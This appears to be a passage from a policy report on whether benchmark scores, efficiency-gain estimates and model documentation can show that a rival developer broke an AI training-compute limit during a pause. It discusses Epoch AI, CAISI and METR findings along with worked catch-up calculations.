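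### From capability to training compute

To connect the scale with compute, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family, algorithmic efficiency is constant, so any difference in capability should come from training compute. They assumed the relationship

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b is higher for better training methods. If a rival's model is ahead of a reference model by some amount, the reference method would have needed e^(amount/k) times as much compute to match it. Multiplying the reference model's training compute by that factor gives the rival's effective compute.

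Nobody knows k very well. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate it for only three model families, all from Meta and with four models each. They found k = 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. On their scale, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. A model one year ahead of the reference would therefore have 26 times its effective compute at the average k, but 16 times at the highest k and 98 times at the lowest.

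Dividing effective compute (E) by algorithmic efficiency (A) then gives training compute (C). In logarithms, this is

log C = log E − log A

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's scores imply an effective compute of 10^26.5 FLOP (about 3.2 × 10^26), and that analysts believe its efficiency is between 3 and 30 times the reference level. Dividing effective compute by efficiency gives the compute the rival actually used, which is between about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

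If the compute limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it falls in the middle of this range, and the analysts cannot tell whether the rival complied. The rival complied only if its efficiency is above about 10.5, and both higher and lower values are well within what the analysts consider possible. If their estimate of effective compute could also be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

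Under the same assumptions, a model's scores alone would prove a violation only if they implied an effective compute above 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which a rival could not reach within the permitted compute even at thirtyfold efficiency. Below 9 × 10^25, the rival would be within the limit even at threefold efficiency. Between these values, the scores are compatible with both compliance and violation. That tenfold gap corresponds to about 0.39 units of capability, or more than eight months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

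### How well the method has worked

Epoch AI has used a version of this method to look for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. It is simpler than the calculation above because it doesn't use a common scale. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, analysts take models with known training compute and fit a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. They then use each curve to estimate compute from the investigated model's score, and take the median of these estimates.

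To account for differences in efficiency, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then checked the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is quite accurate for a method that needs so little information, but not accurate enough to enforce a limit. For example, the method estimated that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so Alibaba would have been falsely accused of breaking a limit of 10^25.

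The worst overestimate among the named models was for DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor. Epoch's method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. One would expect this error if DeepSeek trained its models more efficiently than the developers Epoch compared it with. Anyone who relies on this method is most likely to wrongly accuse developers that train unusually efficiently.

The errors can be much larger when an analyst chooses poor comparison models. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3 a score of 132.4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a score of 128.1. Llama had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An analyst who compared V3 only with Llama would have concluded that V3 had taken even more, because it scored higher. By DeepSeek's account, V3 had taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much as Llama.

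Estimates from test results can also miss a violation if the developer used compute inefficiently. On the same version of the index, DeepSeek-R1 scored 138.0 and xAI's Grok 3 scored 138.1. DeepSeek's later figures imply a total training compute of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, while Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's at 4.6 × 10^26, roughly 130 times as much. Analysts who assumed that xAI was as efficient as DeepSeek would have concluded that Grok 3 complied with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, although Epoch AI's estimate is 46 times that limit.

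The models in these comparisons also differ in kind, because R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch does not use its method on reasoning models, because their extra inference compute may change the relationship between scores and training compute. This is a serious gap, since every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the autumn of 2025 was a reasoning model, according to Ho and colleagues.

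For such models, Epoch instead estimates compute from what it knows about the developer's hardware and earlier products. Its database grades estimates by how far off they might be. The 90% range extends a factor of 3 in either direction for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade, and 31 for the "speculative" grade. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a 90% range of about 10^24 to 10^27.

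### Watching for a sudden acceleration

Analysts might do better to look for a change in how fast a rival's models improve than to estimate the compute behind one model. If the models had been improving steadily under a pause and then started improving twice as fast, a hidden training run would be one possible reason. Ho and colleagues tested how soon analysts could detect such a change from benchmark scores.

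The researchers simulated an acceleration in AI capabilities so that they could decide when it happened. In a typical setup, developers release 600 models over ten years, and capabilities rise at a constant rate until the start of 2027, when the rate doubles. The difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and the simulation adds random noise to the results. The researchers gave their statistical model only the scores, to see whether it could recover the AI models' capabilities. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the line became steep enough after the bend.

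With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration across all models within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it had not. The researchers recommend using the method with other evidence to decide what to investigate further.

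The method would work even less well on a single suspect. In the simulation, about 15 new models appear every three months, so the method soon has plenty of data on the new trend. One laboratory may release only a handful of models in a year, so its rivals might need much longer than three months to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model.

### The jump that came with reasoning models

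Ho and colleagues also ran their test on real scores and estimated that in April 2024 the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detection.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) re-examined the acceleration with more data. Epoch compared eight trend lines on four measures of capability: its own index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

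Epoch could not attribute the acceleration to a single change, because several happened within a few months. Developers used more inference compute, they did much more reinforcement learning in post-training, and their models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Under a limit on training compute, developers could still lawfully use more inference compute, but reinforcement learning might count towards the limit. Outsiders who saw only the scores would see them rise faster whichever change was responsible, and a wave of hidden training runs could produce a similar rise.

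The step from V3 to R1 shows how misleading this could be. On the earlier version of Epoch's index, R1 scored 5.6 points more than V3, which DeepSeek had released less than four weeks before. Converted to the scale of Ho and colleagues, with their average value of k, that gain corresponds to roughly four times as much effective compute. Yet by DeepSeek's own figures, the additional training took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training. An analyst who expected efficiency to change slowly would have suspected a new training run several times the size of V3's.

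WeirdML was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not been training models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to see. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. An uneven pattern like this might help investigators distinguish reinforcement learning from a much larger pre-training run, which would presumably improve a model more broadly, but it would be a weak clue because a cheater could do both.

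The acceleration may also have been smaller than it looks. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the intervals on Epoch's index depend on modelling assumptions, and researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. A shared error might therefore explain why more than one measure sped up in 2024.

### Errors in the scores

Small errors in test scores cause large errors in the compute estimate, because scores rise slowly with compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that a model trained with ten times as much compute scores about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. At that rate, a score that is 3 points too high inflates the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8 (10^(3/12)), and a score that is 10 points too high inflates it by a factor of 6.8.

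Errors of 10 points in test scores do occur. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in how the two set up the test. Scores also vary on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults. Epoch found that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, could move GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the difference was up to 15 points.

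Inference compute has a similar effect. Epoch scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 136.2 on the earlier index when it answered without extended reasoning, and at 139.2 when it could reason for up to 64,000 tokens. The weights and training compute were the same, but on the scale of Ho and colleagues the higher score would correspond to about twice as much training compute. The current index uses each model's highest score across such settings, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do but makes the index less suitable for working out how the developer trained it.

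A model may also score well because benchmark questions circulating online ended up in its training text along with their answers, and it memorised them. Developers can also tune a model to the style of a popular test without using its questions. In both cases, the score rises without a matching increase in general ability.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning to benchmarks by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers publicised. The difference was not statistically significant, but if real, it would roughly double an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. That would affect Chinese models in particular, since many of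 the leading ones have open weights.

The tests can also be faulty. Epoch reports errors in 43% of the problems in the main part of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch has since produced a corrected version and rescales the old scores.

### Developers' scores and independent tests of Chinese models

Governments can avoid some of these problems by testing a rival's model themselves. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones. Two months later, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

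The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them non-public, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Its results for V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 include these:

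| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

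The gap is small on well-known tests and large on the others. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the well-known tests, or their questions may have leaked into its training data. Two of those tests are also so easy for current models that both models score at least 90%, which leaves little room for a difference. Leaks alone can't explain the hacking result either, because the CTF-Archive challenges are public.

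There is no sign that DeepSeek made up its scores. CAISI reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score while checking its own test setup. Epoch AI compared reported and independent scores on the same test for one model from each of eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found no significant difference for any. For R1, DeepSeek had reported 71.5% and Epoch measured 71.7%. But a developer that reports every score honestly can still make its model look better than it is by choosing which tests to report.

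The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026 and placed its programming ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI rated it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and reports that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

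Independent tests can be incomplete or distrusted. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well below the best American models. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. A suspect under a pause could restrict access in the same way. China might also distrust any result from CAISI, because its official duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI.

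In a dispute about a compute limit, however, CAISI's results for V4 would have helped DeepSeek. Developers now have commercial reasons to make their models look strong, but under a pause a high score would be incriminating. The two assessments of V4 differ by about six months of progress, or roughly a factor of five in effective compute at the pace and average k that Ho and colleagues measured. If the illustrative figure of 10^26.5 FLOP came from benchmarks the developer chose, and independent tests lowered it by that factor, the estimate of training compute would fall from between 10^25 and 10^26 to between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The whole range would be below the limit of 3 × 10^25, so analysts who had been unable to reach a verdict would clear the rival.

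## How much capability can be gained below a compute limit

In the worked example with a limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the verdict depended on assuming that the rival trained between 3 and 30 times as efficiently as the reference method. Analysts in a real dispute would have to defend such a range. They would also have to keep revising it, because developers find better methods every year and a compute limit does not stop them from using them. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers disagree and partly because they measured different things.

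### How long a lawful developer needs to catch up

Suppose a pause limits training to L FLOP per model, and the best model from before the pause took G times as much. On the first day, nobody can lawfully build its equal. If efficiency then grows by a factor r each year, a training run at the limit is worth L × r^t of first-day compute after t years. It matches the old frontier when r^t = G, which gives

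t = ln G / ln r

| Gap (G) | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 50 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 500 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |

A gap of 50 is realistic. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 3, from early 2025, is 46 times a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 460 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Lowering a limit tenfold adds about two years of delay at r = 3 but only one year at r = 10. To hold lawful capability constant, negotiators would have to divide the limit by r every year.

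The formula also gives the rate at which efficiency must have grown for a rival to have built a given model lawfully. Suppose the gap was 50 and a rival releases a model as good as the old frontier. Six months into the pause, efficiency must have been growing 2,500-fold a year (50^2), far above any central estimate. After one year the required rate is 50-fold a year, at the edge of what specialists think possible. After two years it is about 7-fold, and after four years about 2.7-fold, slightly below the long-run average. Such a model is therefore strong grounds for suspicion in the first months of a pause, but by the fourth year one would expect it from a laboratory that kept the rules.

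Analysts could easily get G wrong, because the best model before a pause may not have been trained efficiently. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched Grok 3's index score with roughly 1/130 of its training compute. Someone who compared Grok 3's training compute with a limit of 10^25 would have expected lawful developers to need years to catch up, although DeepSeek had already done so with about a third of the permitted compute. Analysts should instead estimate how much compute the most efficient known method would need to match the old frontier, and divide that by the limit.

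### What the estimates of efficiency gains measure

Researchers most often cite an estimate that the required training compute halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. It comes from a 2024 paper that Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. The paper fits a formula to how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, given each model's size, training data and date. It estimates a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but concludes that better methods contributed less to progress over the decade than larger training runs.

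Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since criticized it. His February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the estimate a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

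The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead of text prediction. In their equation, capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, the method term b rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models that were not distilled from others. With the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which model family they used to estimate k. It was about 9 when they followed the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones.

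*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty with the 10^24 limit. For each capability level, the analysis finds the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach it, then fits a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median across all capability levels, and about 60-fold per year in a weighted average. The overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

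This is called catch-up progress because it measures how little compute developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. That is the right measure for a lawful developer trying to reach the pre-pause frontier, but trend lines fitted to so few models are unreliable. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

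Amodei's figure of about 4 is an industry insider's guess. His 2025 essay describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company get the same result for less money. He says companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally 10. He also counts ways to run a model more efficiently on the same hardware, which save money but do not reduce the number of operations, so they would not help a developer stay below a limit counted in FLOP.

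Another common figure, about threefold a year, measures how fast the cost of running finished models falls, not the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price customers pay to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The researchers then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware costs, which left a factor of about 3. A developer can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer may replace a larger one that is expensive to run. A fall in running costs therefore doesn't show that a developer could train the same model with less compute.

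| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to close a 50-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 paper | Compute to reach a given quality of text prediction | 2.8 | 3.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a finished model | 3 | Does not apply |
| Amodei | Cost of training, including better use of chips | 4 | 2.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given capability score | 6 | 2.2 years |
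| Epoch AI, 2026 essay | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | Compute to catch up with an earlier model | 20 | 1.3 years |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but notes that different approaches all suggest a gain of several times a year. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, and it did far better on a general-knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

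### Byrnes's objection

The figures from Epoch AI's 2024 paper, Amodei and *The Price of Progress* imply halving times of 8, 6 and about 7½ months, respectively. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Byrnes attributes the falling price of use mainly to distillation, since small models improve whenever developers have a better large model to train them on. On this view, Epoch AI's eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of the growing size of training runs.

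Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips are hard to connect. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But each chip is only doing as much as it did before the purchase, and the extra chips already count towards the company's compute.

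Byrnes's own estimate is that, apart from the transformer itself and the correct choice of settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. That is about 30% a year. To check this, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes's rough breakdown is

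600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data)

Only improvements to the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than seven years. But the breakdown is only a plausible guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

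One commenter replied to Byrnes with published utilisation figures for large training runs, which had changed by less than a factor of two since 2019. This supports the view that better use of chips cannot produce an ever-growing gain. The same commenter listed many techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that Byrnes's main source had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that roughly doubles efficiency by itself. Hans Gundlach, who led the work for that source, replied that it was meant to cover innovations only up to 2023. Byrnes added some allowance for newer techniques.

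Another commenter objected that Byrnes leaves reinforcement learning and other post-training out of the efficiency figures. These methods let a small model do what previously took a much larger one, so the commenter would count them as gains in efficiency. The objection is correct under a compute limit, because an inspector would not care whether a gain came from a new architecture, better data or better post-training, as long as total training compute stayed below the limit. The step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was such a gain. It was equivalent to roughly four times as much effective compute and used about 5% more GPU-hours.

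*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between the figures as informative. It pools inference prices with three other measures of efficiency and gives prices half of the total weight. That makes sense for the paper's subject, how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips, but giving inference prices that much weight would be a mistake in a dispute about a training limit.

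### Better data and gains that need scale

Byrnes's claim about growing training runs relies on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, the researchers trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, but all the components together saved only 7.9-fold. Even after including other papers' estimates for techniques they did not test, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

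Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. In the researchers' tests, the LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend holds up to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage there would be about 350-fold. The other large gain came in 2022, when developers corrected how they divided compute between a model's size and its training data. The researchers could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

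Whether efficiency gains depend on scale matters a great deal for a pause. If developers switched from LSTMs to transformers, invented nothing further, and built larger models every year, their efficiency relative to the LSTM would still rise each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Under a fixed compute limit, that growth would stop. An analyst who projected the historical average rate of efficiency gains into a pause would then overestimate how much lawful developers could improve, and might accept a model from a hidden training run as one trained within the limit.

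Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured gains at a fixed amount of compute. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP per model, the 2025 text brought a 12-fold gain over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe. Together they brought only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap would take almost nine years.

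The low figure is more of a lower bound than a prediction. The proposed limits are at least 100,000 times larger than 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han left out post-training and synthetic data, and they point out that many model improvements mainly keep very large training runs stable. Developers limited to 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would still benefit from nearly all of those improvements.

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most of the gain to data, although Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more. Scale may have the opposite effect on data gains. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have capacity to spare for mediocre text. If so, developers under a compute limit could still make the kind of improvement that works best on the models they are allowed to build.

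Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. Another is that models had improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. The second observation is more useful for assessing a pause because it comes from large models and from conditions close to those a compute limit would create. Ho attributes the improvement more to better data than to methods that depend on scale.

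### Research with less compute

The catch-up formula assumes that r stays constant, but a pause could change r, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute. If efficiency grew tenfold in the first year and threefold a year after that, a 50-fold gap would take about 2.5 years to close, instead of 1.7 years at a constant tenfold rate.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the computation in the experiments that first introduced it. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. About half would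 have been possible even if nobody could have used more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s.

Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed significant compute to develop, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and most later work showing that the methods still worked at larger scale. On the other hand, Barnett notes that researchers short of compute would use it more carefully and might look for different kinds of improvement.

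Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about what a limit could achieve. They argue that regulatory restrictions on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress, because an idea that helps at large scale may look useless in a small experiment. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

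Both arguments are weaker under a limit on each training run than under a limit on a laboratory's total compute. A laboratory allowed to train models with up to 10^25 FLOP could test each idea at that scale. It would miss ideas that only help above 10^25 FLOP, but it could not lawfully use those. It could also run many such tests, since the compute Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 3 would be enough for 46 runs at the limit. A pause would slow research much more if it also reduced the number of chips a laboratory may use, or if inspectors enforced the restrictions on algorithmic research in MIRI's draft treaty.

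### AI systems that improve training methods

Under a compute limit, developers could still use existing models to work on better training methods. If Amodei is right that AI has greatly sped up AI development since the summer of 2026, doing so could raise r well above its historical average. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, but outsiders have now examined part of his claim.

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that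 faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR's interval for the speed-up is about 1.3- to 3-fold. Lorica notes that the central estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

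METR's estimate is of capability growth, so it must be converted before use in the catch-up formula. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, frontier models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, with 0.297 coming from better methods and 0.253 from larger training runs. If total progress doubled while the contribution of larger runs stayed the same, better methods would have to contribute 0.847 units a year, nearly three times as much as before. The time to close a 50-fold gap would then fall from 2.2 years to about nine months. If total progress were 1.4 times as fast instead, it would fall to about 15 months.

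This conversion probably overstates the effect under a pause. Some of the faster progress may come from greater use of inference compute, which raises scores without making training more efficient. Anthropic also made this progress with a growing supply of chips, on which both AI systems and human researchers could run experiments. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An analyst in 2027 who assumed that efficiency was growing at the 2012–2023 average would risk wrongly accusing a laboratory of breaking the pause when it had only made good use of AI systems in its research.

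How much AI already drives progress is disputed even at Anthropic. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and research automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the study's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

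*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test with a less impressive result. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, self-distillation policy optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test had seen it. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but the better one achieved only 15% of the gain from the human method.

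These results are compatible because AI may greatly speed up research by writing code, running experiments and preparing data, while people still supply most of the new ideas. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data, and Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve data rapidly just by testing many alternatives. A developer might therefore raise r considerably before any AI system can invent a new training method by itself.

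### The lag of developers with less compute

The lag between leading models and those of developers with less compute offers a partly independent check on estimates of algorithmic progress. If a follower matches the frontier of eight months ago with a tenth of the compute, then closing a tenfold compute gap takes about eight months. The time grows with the logarithm of the gap, so closing a hundredfold gap would take about sixteen months.

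CAISI's 2026 tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and GLM-5.2 about six months behind. In January 2025, Amodei gave a similar lag of 7 to 10 months for DeepSeek.

To turn these lags into an estimate of r, analysts would also need to know how much less compute the Chinese developers used, which is much less certain. Two assumptions show how much depends on it:

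| Follower's compute | Implied yearly gain (r) | Time to close a 50-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 5 to 9 | 21 to 28 months |
| A tenth of the leader's | 32 to 100 | 10 to 14 months |

Both rows imply faster progress than the historical average of 2.8, and the second is at or above the upper end of Ho's range. This somewhat supports the higher estimates, at least for developers who are catching up. But a follower can read about the leader's methods, hire people who know them, and distil the leader's model, which the first developer to reach that level could not do.

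Much of that help would remain available during a pause, because the old models would still exist, but it would run out once a developer reached their level. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the cost of matching the teacher model but does not by itself take a student further. Analysts should therefore apply the fast catch-up rates only up to the level of the best pre-pause models, and a slower rate beyond it. Suppose the gap was 50, r was 30 up to the old frontier, and it was 6 afterwards. A lawful developer would match the old frontier after about 14 months and would need another 15 months to build a model with ten times its effective compute. If a rival released such a model after 18 months, it would look almost lawful judged by the catch-up rate alone, but on these assumptions it would have come nearly a year too early.

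## What a model's weights, answers and documentation reveal about its training

An estimate of a rival's training compute based on test scores and assumed rates of progress can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Analysts can sometimes reduce that uncertainty by examining the model itself and its documentation. How much they can learn depends on whether the developer has published the weights, offers the model only through a website or programming interface, or has described the training in a technical report. They may also find signs that the developer copied some of the model's abilities from another model.

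### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its total and active parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. The weights alone are therefore not enough to estimate training compute with the rule of thumb (6 × active parameters × training tokens).

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to a blog post by the vendor Miraflow. The post also gives a training set of 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who had only the weights would have to guess the number of tokens from what other developers do, and they do very different things:

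| Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens for K2 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the ratio DeepMind recommended in 2022) | 0.64 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 484 (from the published figures for K2) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,875 (Meta's Llama 3 8B) | 60 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

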